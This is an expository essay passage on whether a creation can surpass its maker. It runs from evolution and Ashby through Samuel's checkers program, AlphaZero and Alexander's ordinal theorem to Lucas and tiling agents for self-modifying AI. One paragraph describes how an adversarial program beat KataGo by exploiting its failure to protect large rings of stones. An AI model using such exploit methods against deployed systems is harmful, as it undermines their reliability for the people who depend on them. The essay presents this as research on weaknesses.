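The example shows less about how fast selection works. Dembski and Marks calculate how long it takes in a simple case, where a string of *L* binary digits starts out wrong at every position. A program repeatedly flips one digit at random and keeps the change if it brings the string closer to the target. On average it needs *L*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*L*) flips. For 133 digits, about as hard a target as the WEASEL phrase, this is about 728 flips, compared with some 10⁴⁰ guesses for a blind search. But progress slows as fewer errors remain, from a first flip that is certain to help to a last error that takes 133 flips on average to correct.

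Evolution on Earth has been far slower than this. The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation* dates the first cell to 4 billion years ago. Evolution can also stall on a low fitness peak, where no small change increases fitness. Felsenstein and English think humans are almost certainly not the fittest organisms possible and may be stuck in one isolated region of the fitness landscape. Our existence also doesn't show that evolution usually produces intelligence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did.

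It is also unclear which other makers can do what natural selection did. The computer scientist Peter Jeavons argues in the journal *Zygon* that experience with evolutionary algorithms supports the claim that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning. An engineer who wants to evolve a program has to represent it so that small changes usually have small effects. Otherwise, her search will work little better than random guessing.

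The Technium argues that a frog could not invent a mind greater than its own, and that humans may also be unable to. Evolution proves that greater things can come from lesser ones, but not that people can make every possible mind. The warning is fair when a mind has to be designed, since a frog would certainly fail to design a better one. But our ancestors included animals no cleverer than frogs, and they only had to reproduce for human minds to evolve eventually.

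A maker who relies on selection still needs a way to tell which results are better. A pigeon breeder with a stopwatch can breed birds that fly faster than any she has owned, without knowing how wings work or being able to fly herself. To breed wiser pigeons, she would have to judge which of two birds was wiser, and it is unclear whether she could still do this once the birds were wiser than she was.

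## Game programs that outplay their designers

Games are a good place to look for a creation that has surpassed its maker, because anyone who knows the rules can tell who won, whereas it can be hard to tell which of two minds is wiser. The argument that no machine could ever surpass its maker is older than the electronic computer.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

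Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people take it to mean that a machine can never do anything new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught. Others take it to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him constantly, usually because he had worked something out too hastily. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

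But surprise is a low standard. The answer to a long multiplication can surprise the person who set it, and a machine that surprises its designer may still be worse than her at everything that matters. Turing's proposal for building a thinking machine is a better reply to Lovelace. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would teach one *child machine*, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who found a weakness could often think of a way to correct it.

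Turing added that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. If so, the machine could come to do things its teacher did not know how to order it to do. But he admitted he had no very convincing arguments that the plan would work.

### Ashby's question

W. Ross Ashby made the problem more precise in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, and in a talk the same year. He excluded the case where the machine wins just by calculating further ahead. If the designer can look three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead too. Neither can follow the game to its end, so each has to judge which of the positions it can foresee is best. To outplay the designer, the machine must judge better than he does, although he has no better judgement to give it.

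Ashby answered that the designer does not have to supply the judgement. A random source can generate changes to the machine's rules, and the machine can keep those that win games. According to an editor's introduction to Ashby's essays in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, such a machine can show more design than its designer put in, because it also uses information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. Descartes could have accepted this, since the total cause would include the environment, but the machine could still beat its human designer.

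Some arithmetic shows what the method costs. Suppose one random rule in 1,000 judges positions better than the designer's rule. The chance of finding at least one such rule in 3,000 trials is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The machine also has to recognise the better rule when it finds one. Suppose the rule wins 52% of its games against the designer's, and ignore draws. Luck alone makes the score of two equal players vary around 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√*n* after *n* games. For a lead of two percentage points to stand out at the usual 95% level, the machine needs

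*n* ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400 games

Fully testing all 3,000 rules would take 7.2 million games. At an hour per game, the designer would need more than 800 years of continuous play to play them himself.

In practice the machine could drop most rules early, because a rule that wins one game in ten looks bad after about ten games. Rules exactly as good as the designer's are harder to reject, since one in 40 will pass the test by luck. If 400 of the 3,000 rules are this good, about ten will pass, along with one or two of the three that are better. Most of the rules that passed would then be no better than the designer's, and the machine would have to test them all again. Selection can produce a player better than its designer, but to do so in a reasonable time, the designer needs opponents that play fast and a better source of new rules than chance.

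### Amplifying selection

Ashby returned to the subject in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He argued that producing answers is easy. A child doodling symbols may write a true equation, but is just as ready to write a false one. With some mathematical experience, the child stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby concluded that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones.

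He then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He wrote that medieval engineers must often have said something similar about power, since no lever or pulley gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory turning. The stoker uses a little energy to bring a much larger source into action, and energy is still conserved.

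Ashby thought that selection could work in the same two stages. For example, a man who knows two plumbers decides which one to telephone, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit choice has brought about a selection more than 15 times larger.

The example shows that selection can be amplified, but it is less convincing about intelligence. Looking up a number takes very little intelligence, however long the directory is, so it doesn't show that the secretary is cleverer than her employer. Bits measure how far someone has narrowed the possibilities, not how hard that was. But Ashby said at the start that he was asking only how to get answers to problems, not what intelligence really is. His argument works on those terms, because a machine that finds answers its designer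 could not has done what he wanted.

Ashby's most serious concern was the time the search would take. The search is far shorter if the machine can get each part of the answer right separately, as with evolution on a smooth fitness landscape, and he thought many real problems can be partly divided in this way. He considered chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain because the value of a position often changes sharply when a piece moves a single square.

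### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways it learned.

In the first method, rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the saved score, which already accounted for further moves, so it effectively looked further ahead. With about 53,000 positions saved, it became what Samuel called a "better-than-average novice". It improved most in the opening and the endgame.

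The second method improved the program's judgement. The program scored a position by giving each of its features a weight and adding up the results. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, illustrates the idea with three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. Their weights might be 10, 3 and 2, or they might be 9, 4 and 4. Suppose a player can choose between two moves that lead to these positions:

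| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 10, 3, 2 | Score with 9, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| Move B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 59 | 68 |

The first set of weights favours A and the second favours B. A program can therefore change how it plays without anyone writing a new rule.

Samuel gave the program the rules of checkers and a list of features he thought might matter. He called the list redundant and incomplete, and he did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether it was good or bad. To give the program a direction, he fixed the principle that being ahead in pieces is good. A learning copy of the program then played against another copy. After each move, the learning copy compared its score for the position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the features' weights to reduce the difference. If it proved better, its opponent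 took over its weights and the process continued. Training a game program on games against copies of itself is called *self-play*.

Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote it. According to Wiener, it beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. But Samuel said he was no expert at checkers, and after some instruction and practice he was able to beat the program again.

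Samuel's losses to his program do not quite settle Ashby's question, because a computer looks ahead more reliably than a person does. But adjusting the weights did not make the computer faster, so when that method turned a losing program into a winning one, the improvement came from better judgement, which Samuel had not supplied. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, who won a rematch the following year.

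### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the checkers program as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". A checkers program that beat its programmer was no longer completely under his control, and people who had played such machines said the machines showed originality. Wiener also worried that machines worked so fast that people might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished.

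Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

This is an odd claim from Samuel, who had shown the year before that a program could learn to beat its author. His claim and Wiener's are compatible because they are about different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether their intelligence can reach or surpass the human level. Wiener meant that a machine can perform better than its designer and do things that the designer cannot foresee or stop in time. Samuel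 meant that a machine has no purposes of its own, since his program played checkers only because he had set it to.

Samuel's own result shows that Wiener was right about performance. Samuel put in the procedure that produced the skill, and he could say that he therefore put in the skill, but the two are different. Wiener granted that in one sense the designer builds all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he pointed out that the designer need not foresee the habits it will acquire, and that if Samuel had foreseen them all, he would have had no trouble beating his program.

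Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed with him about machines' purposes must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. But someone could hold that people have real wills that come from sources such as their genes and upbringing. In that case, a machine's goals could be its own even if they came from its programmer, though a checkers program gives little reason to think that its goals are.

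Samuel and Wiener did not persuade each other. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel preferred the earlier paper, in which Wiener had written that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity embodied in them and not from any independent will. Samuel thought that this was still true.

Wiener also connected Samuel's games with theology. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a kind of game against the God who created him. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, could play a significant game with his own creature. An omniscient God would know the best move in every chess position, as most adults do in noughts and crosses, so no creature could give him a real contest. Samuel lost to his program because he lacked such knowledge, and having made the program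 gave him no advantage in play.

### The route Ashby had ruled out

For decades chess programs improved mainly by looking more moves ahead. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) traces this approach to a 1950 article by the mathematician Claude Shannon. The program examines each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays as well as possible.

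Ashby had thought such a search was hopeless. In his 1956 paper he supposed that each side had ten men with about six moves each, and he estimated that examining two moves by each player would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. He had multiplied the options of all ten men together, as if they moved at once. In chess only one man moves at a time, so a player has about 60 options each turn. Two moves by each player give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the machine could examine in 13 seconds.

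Wiener's friends expected chess machines to reach master level in 10 to 25 years. The program Belle earned the US master title in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Deep Blue's designers could not have beaten Kasparov or their own machine. In Ashby's terms, though, Deep Blue beat its designers more than it outplayed them, because it relied on enormous amounts of calculation and grandmasters had helped tune how it evaluated positions. Ensmenger argues that deep search won tournaments but taught researchers little about intelligence and drew them away from more fruitful work.

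### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Calculation alone failed in Go, because the board has 361 points and good positions are hard to recognise by counting anything. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, was the first program to beat a leading professional, defeating Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned to imitate human players.

Its successor had no human games to imitate. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned entirely by self-play. It used one neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a position and gives two outputs: *p*, the probability it assigns to each move, and *v*, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The training worked as follows:

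1. Before each move, the program looked ahead 1,600 times, mostly along lines that the network rated highly. This usually gave better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess.
2. It chose a move according to π and continued until the game ended with a result *z*, which was 1 or −1.
3. The training procedure adjusted the network so that *p* moved towards π and *v* moved towards *z*.
4. The improved network made the next round of looking ahead better, and the cycle began again.

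Apart from a small term that discouraged large weights, step 3 reduced the error

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible moves. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term was 0.64, and the adjustment pushed the forecast upwards. Each game therefore helped to correct millions of numbers at once, whereas in the earlier arithmetic a game only helped to accept or reject a single rule.

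To separate progress from luck, AlphaGo Zero's training procedure replaced the old version with a new one only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games between them. The standard error over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score, which is about as strong evidence of improvement as 52% over 2,400 games.

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, applied a similar method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

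| Program and game | Training time | Games of self-play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
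| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times are slightly misleading, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person about 5,000 years of nonstop play at an hour a game.

Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000. AlphaZero therefore outplayed Stockfish in something close to Ashby's sense, by judging better while calculating less. But 60,000 positions a second is still far more than its designers could examine, so a fairer test of Ashby's question is AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search, simply choosing the move it rated highest. It was rated 3,055, compared with 3,144 on the same scale for the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion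 5–0 in 2015. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found signs that a similar chess network considers some future moves internally, so AlphaGo Zero's network may also have been looking ahead to some extent. Even so, the network's rating is the best evidence that a machine can judge a game better than the people who made it.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go differently from people. It rediscovered many standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later dropped some of them for others it rated higher. But it was slow to learn ladders, a simple kind of chase that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

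### Grandmasters as pupils

If a program finds good ideas that no human has had, people may be able to learn them. Schut and colleagues tested this with four leading chess grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025).

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of the network improved after training on positions that showed it, and new if human games could not account for the way it appeared in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than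 on the first set.

The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers. It counted a solution as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, so a player could have improved by getting used to the kinds of moves the program chooses. Still, it gives some reason to think that people can learn part of AlphaZero's knowledge that humans had not found themselves. Because the researchers selected for teachable patterns, the result gives little indication of how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

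The grandmasters improved after a machine had surpassed them, as Samuel did when he practised. Makers can keep improving after they make something. But people have no prospect of catching up with machines in chess this way, because they learn a few ideas at a time and calculate far more slowly.

### What the designers still supplied

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game and the goal of winning, and wrote its learning procedure. A follower of Lovelace could say that AlphaZero only worked out the consequences of what they put in.

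AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules and the goal of chess, but this does not make them equal to their program. A person who knows only the rules loses to any club player. The designers put chess skill into AlphaZero only in the sense that someone who writes down the axioms of geometry also supplies every theorem. Human champions did not invent the rules or the goal either, and nobody credits Kasparov's victories to the people who did.

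MuZero, a later program, relied less on information from its designers (Schrittwieser et al., 2020). It learned to predict the consequences of moves and did not use the rules when looking ahead. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. Its designers still supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game.

The test of success is harder to do without. Wiener wrote that a machine can learn any task that has a clear, objective criterion of success, and he contrasted such tasks with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning means nothing. A chess program's maker can recognise checkmate even if she can't force it against a strong opponent, so her test still works after the program becomes a better player than she is. The test also takes so little computation that it can be run millions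 of times. Few people would know how to write such a test for good government or a good novel. The success of self-play therefore shows that makers can create something better than themselves at tasks where they can reliably recognise success, but not whether they can do so at other tasks.

### Game programs in 2026

In 2026 no human can compete on level terms with the best programs at chess, shogi or Go. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, searches many moves ahead and has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020. In 2024 its developers released a version without the last of the hand-written evaluation rules.

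There is a known limit to how well a checkers program can play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved, after 18 years of computation, that neither side can force a win from the starting position. No later program can beat one that never makes a losing mistake, and even that program could only draw with a designer who also played perfectly.

Each of these programs has mastered only the games on which it trained. AlphaZero's learning method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go. A member of the team that built it can learn both games, though not to play them nearly as well, and can also do unrelated things such as cooking. These programs have surpassed their makers at particular tasks but are far from equalling them in general ability.

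Even within one game, superhuman programs can have weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, mostly by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program, however. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned its method and won 14 of 15 games against a program of KataGo's class without a computer's help during play. Later training made KataGo harder to beat with such attacks, but researchers found new ones that worked.

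## A proof that a maker who knows its creation must exceed it

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has proved a theorem about idealised machines. If a truthful machine creates another truthful machine, and knows both the creation's code and that the creation is truthful, then the maker is strictly more intelligent than the creation. By contrast, AlphaZero's makers could read every number in its network but could not beat it at chess.

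*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the formal proof, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) retells it for a wider audience. Alexander calls a machine truthful if everything it treats as knowledge is true. He measures intelligence by one kind of mathematical knowledge, roughly how far a machine can count past infinity.

### Programs that print programs

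Counting past infinity requires *ordinals*, numbers that mark positions in a sequence. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program counts as a *notation* if everything it prints is a notation. A program that prints nothing qualifies automatically, and the other notations are built up from it. Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits this definition, which excludes programs that print themselves. The ordinal of a notation is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

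| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | The program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that keeps adding another `Print` | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

Anyone can continue to ω + 2 and ω + 3 by adding one more print command each time. To get past all of these, someone has to notice the pattern and write a second loop that prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. This new program has the ordinal ω · 2. Further jumps of this kind lead to ω · 3, ω² and far beyond, without end.

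Alexander conjectures that each jump takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before. He therefore defines a machine's level as the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a notation. The machine must know that the program is a notation, since it could copy out a program without knowing what the program prints.

### How the proof works

Suppose the creation can name exactly the ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its level is then ω, the smallest ordinal above them all. The maker can go one further:

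1. Imagine telling the creation to spend eternity listing the notations it knows. It would list programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. The maker knows the creation's code, so it can write a program, *P*, that prints the same list.
3. The maker knows that the creation is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so the maker knows that *P* is one.
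5. The ordinal of *P* is the smallest above 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is ω.

The maker therefore knows a notation for ω, which the creation does not know, and the maker's level is at least ω + 1. The same steps work whatever the creation's level is, because *P* is always a notation for that ordinal, so the maker's level must be higher.

Leaving part of the design to chance does not let the creation equal its maker. If the maker picks at random from a thousand designs and knows that whichever it picks will be truthful, it must know that all thousand are truthful, and so it ranks above every one of them. Ashby's chess machine also relied on a random source, but its designer had no such knowledge about the rules the source would generate and had to find the good ones by playing games.

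The proof does not depend on one machine having made the other. Any other machine that knew the creation's code and knew it was truthful would also outrank it. A maker who lacks either piece of knowledge is not guaranteed to outrank its creation. Therefore, if a truthful creation equals or outranks its truthful maker, the maker doesn't know the creation's code or doesn't know that it is truthful. Parents do not know their children's code, and natural selection has no knowledge, so the theorem does not limit what either can produce. The von Neumann machine that builds a more complicated offspring carries a full description of it but does not know whether the offspring's beliefs are true.

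Alexander applies the proof to makers by assuming that a machine that designs another on its own will know the new machine's code. He notes that the logician Kurt Gödel anticipated this assumption in a 1951 lecture. Gödel said that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they have only the properties he gave them. He used this to argue that mathematics is not a human creation, since mathematicians do not know everything about it. But he exempted machines, because people build them from existing material and not from nothing, which is close to Gassendi's point about the builder and his house.

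### Chains, copies and secrets

The theorem also implies that a chain of creations must end if each maker knows its creation's code and truthfulness, because a sequence of ordinals cannot fall forever. Suppose a maker at level ω creates a machine, which creates another, and so on. The first creation must be below ω, so its level is finite. If that level is a million, the chain can have at most a million more members. The maker can allow a chain of any finite length by choosing a high enough level for its first creation.

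This corollary does not mention intelligence, so even someone who thinks ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence has to accept that there is no endless chain of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful. In 2019 Alexander argued that this seems to disprove, or at least severely limit, the idea that machines could go on designing better machines indefinitely. He did not rule the idea out entirely, because machines that collaborate on a design might escape the limit.

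A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy will be exactly its equal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, the theorem would put the machine's level above the copy's, but the two levels are the same. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

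Alexander's exception involves two makers. Each writes part of the creation's code and keeps it secret from the other, but trusts the other to do its part properly. Both can then trust the result, but because neither knows the whole code, the theorem does not apply and the creation may outrank both.

Alexander compares this to a biological principle named after Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight. Darwin held that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations, so even plants that normally fertilise themselves must occasionally cross with another plant. By analogy, an endless line of machines that each know their offspring to be truthful must sometimes include a machine with more than one maker. Even a creation with two makers must rank below a single machine that made both of them, if that machine could work out the creation's code and truthfulness from theirs.

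Suppose one of the makers sends her half of the code to the other. The recipient now knows all the creation's code and that it is truthful, so she must outrank it. The creation hasn't changed, but the recipient's level has gone up because she has gained access to everything the creation knows. This suggests that the theorem has more to do with what a maker can learn from its creation than with any limit on what the maker can create.

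### Unlimited time and perfect deduction

Few people seem to have replied to Alexander in print, but he anticipated several objections. One is that real machines do not have infinite time to list what they know. He replies that his machines are an idealisation, like the frictionless planes of physics.

Alexander's machines also know everything that follows from what they know. If a machine knows *A*, and knows that *A* implies *B*, it knows *B*. Logicians often assume this, and Alexander does so openly, but it rules out many of the ways a creation might surpass its maker. Turing thought Lovelace's objection depended on the same assumption, that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, and he considered it false.

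The rules of checkers determine the best move in every position. A person with unlimited time and perfect deduction could work out all of these moves, so an idealised Samuel would never have lost to his program. The real Samuel lost because he had neither. A frictionless plane is a useful model because a very smooth real plane behaves almost like one, but no real checkers player comes close to knowing everything that follows from the rules.

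Alexander grants that a creation might be much faster than its maker, and so do better at any task with a time limit. It might even be too fast for the maker to feasibly simulate, but he argues that the maker doesn't need to run a simulation. The maker can write a general program that simulates any machine that lists notations, paste in the creation's code, and reason about the resulting program without running it. This is correct, and it makes the proof independent of speed. But it also means the theorem is consistent with the creation winning every contest that takes place in the maker's lifetime.

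He adds that successive creations might look more and more capable at first, while their knowledge must decline unless they get outside help. He compares them to the hydra in a mathematical game, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually. The comparison fits the mathematics, but the theorem sets no limit in advance on the length of the chain, which could last for more generations than there are atoms in the universe before it ends.

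### Is counting past infinity a sign of intelligence?

Alexander does not claim his measure is the only true one. He compares it to an IQ score, which people use even though intelligence has many aspects. He accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and bad at naming ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

His main defence is that no machine can climb to the top of the ladder of ordinals. If a program printed all the notations and nothing else, it would be a notation too, so its ordinal would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. The ladder is therefore a better measure than an IQ test, on which a program could get full marks without being otherwise intelligent. Alexander also argues that each large advance up the ladder takes creativity, pattern-matching and an ability to generalise, as anyone can confirm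 by trying to write a program for ω² or beyond.

This is plausible when someone works up to larger ordinals unaided, but Alexander also counts ordinals that a machine learns from others. In one of his examples, an agent knows that a very large ordinal exists because a trusted mathematics professor told it. The agent then ranks at least as high as if it had discovered the ordinal itself.

The maker in the proof also reaches its higher level by trusting its creation. It doesn't have to understand why any of the creation's programs are notations, because it knows that the creation is truthful. It then adds one more ordinal by following a procedure that works on any creation. Suppose a schoolgirl has the code of a machine that knows far more mathematics than anyone alive, and an infallible source assures her that the machine never errs. With unlimited time and perfect deduction, she would outrank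 the machine, although the machine did every hard step in reaching her level. She would know more about ordinals than the machine does, but it would be strange to conclude that it lacks some creativity that she has.

### A creation that goes on learning

A maker may know its creation's code at first, but the creation can then learn from the world. Alexander replies that at any moment the creation will have made only finitely many observations. Someone could tell the maker what these were and repeat the comparison, and the maker would again exceed its creation.

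The reply gives the maker extra knowledge, so it no longer compares the creation with the original maker. A mother given a complete record of everything her daughter had ever seen, heard and read would also know much more than she does now. Without the record, the maker might fall behind. A creation that learns from the world also has more than one source of its abilities, as Ashby pointed out about machines that learn chess by playing. Alexander's lone makers lack this outside help.

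The record is also not enough by itself. If a swindler convinces the creation that some program is a notation when it is not, the creation is no longer truthful. The maker must therefore know that the creation will remain truthful whatever it encounters, or at least that it has remained truthful so far.

### Who knows that a creation is truthful?

This is the hardest premise to satisfy. Alexander argues that a maker who wants a highly intelligent creation will design it not to believe falsehoods, at least in mathematics. But a maker can want its creation to be truthful without knowing that it is. And truthfulness in the proof covers everything the creation would say about ordinals if it listed them forever.

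The makers of a trained system have its code, which consists of a file of numbers and a program that uses them. They could not hold the file in their heads, but the proof only requires that they be able to paste it. But they do not know that the system is truthful. Training adjusts the numbers until the system does well on a test, and its makers learn how reliable it is mainly by trying it on more examples. KataGo's makers had all its code, yet it took an attacking program to expose how badly it misjudged large rings of stones.

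Many trained systems are not truthful. Language models make false statements, some of them about mathematics, so the theorem does not apply to them even if their makers know exactly how unreliable they are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AI research that relies on logical proof, noting that AI's then-recent successes came from moving from logic to statistical learning. The makers of such systems do not meet Alexander's last condition, so his theorem gives them no reason to expect their creations to stay below them.

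A trained system comes closer to meeting this condition if it can announce only results that a separate program has checked. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes how a language model can propose a change along with a proof, which a small, reliable program then checks. Lean, one such checker, tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. If an engineer knows that Lean's rules never lead to a false conclusion, she knows that the announcements are true, even if the language model is unreliable.

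Alexander's theorem does apply in this case, at least to an idealised engineer. She can write a program that prints every program Lean can prove to be a notation. She knows that her program is also a notation, and its ordinal is higher than any the system will ever output. She therefore surpasses the system on Alexander's measure. The system is still better at the work she built it for, and might prove in an afternoon a theorem that she could not prove in her lifetime.

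### Lucas and the last word

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for the stronger claim that people can always outdo any machine they construct. He relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

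For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would have proved a falsehood about what it can prove, which leads to a contradiction. So the system cannot prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true.

Lucas argued that a machine can produce only what its rules allow, so it corresponds to a formal system. It cannot prove its own Gödel formula, but we can see that the formula is true. An engineer could build a second machine that includes this formula, but that machine would have its own Gödel formula. Lucas concluded that "the mind always has the last word".

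He claimed only that if a mind can do even one thing that a given machine cannot, then the mind is not that machine. He expected machines to outdo human minds in many respects, and admitted that the question they fail on is rather trivial.

The usual reply is that we must know the machine is consistent before we can see that its formula is true, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel formula. If we don't know that, we know only that the formula is true *if* the machine is consistent. The machine can prove this too, so we have not outdone it. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are machines too, they may be unable to prove theirs.

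Lucas anticipated this objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and not as a policy, since they withdraw one of the statements when they notice the contradiction. He also thought a mind could give informal reasons for believing it was consistent, even if it could not prove it.

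This may be a reasonable account of people, but Lucas also needs to know that the machine is consistent. He conceded that we can only examine it and see whether it appears to be. That might work for a machine with twenty rules, but in one with millions, a contradiction could stay hidden for centuries, and resolving to avoid contradictions in our own thinking would not help us find it. Lucas's human makers and Alexander's machines therefore need similar knowledge, which is hard for either to get when the creation is complicated.

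Lucas also accepted that a creation might equal its maker. He considered Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have ideas of its own. If people built something too complex for anyone to understand from its parts, and it could answer the Gödel question, Lucas would no longer call it a machine. He would say that its makers had created a mind, much as parents do. His argument therefore limits only creations that work by definite rules.

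### Trusting a stronger successor

Alexander proves that if a maker knows its creation to be truthful, the creation is weaker than its maker. Engineers who want machines to improve themselves safely face the same difficulty, because they would like a machine to prove that a stronger successor can be trusted before building it.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies machines that approve the construction of very similar machines, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved, in some proof system *T*, that the action is safe. To build a successor that also uses *T*, it must first prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be.

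A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is that

if *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

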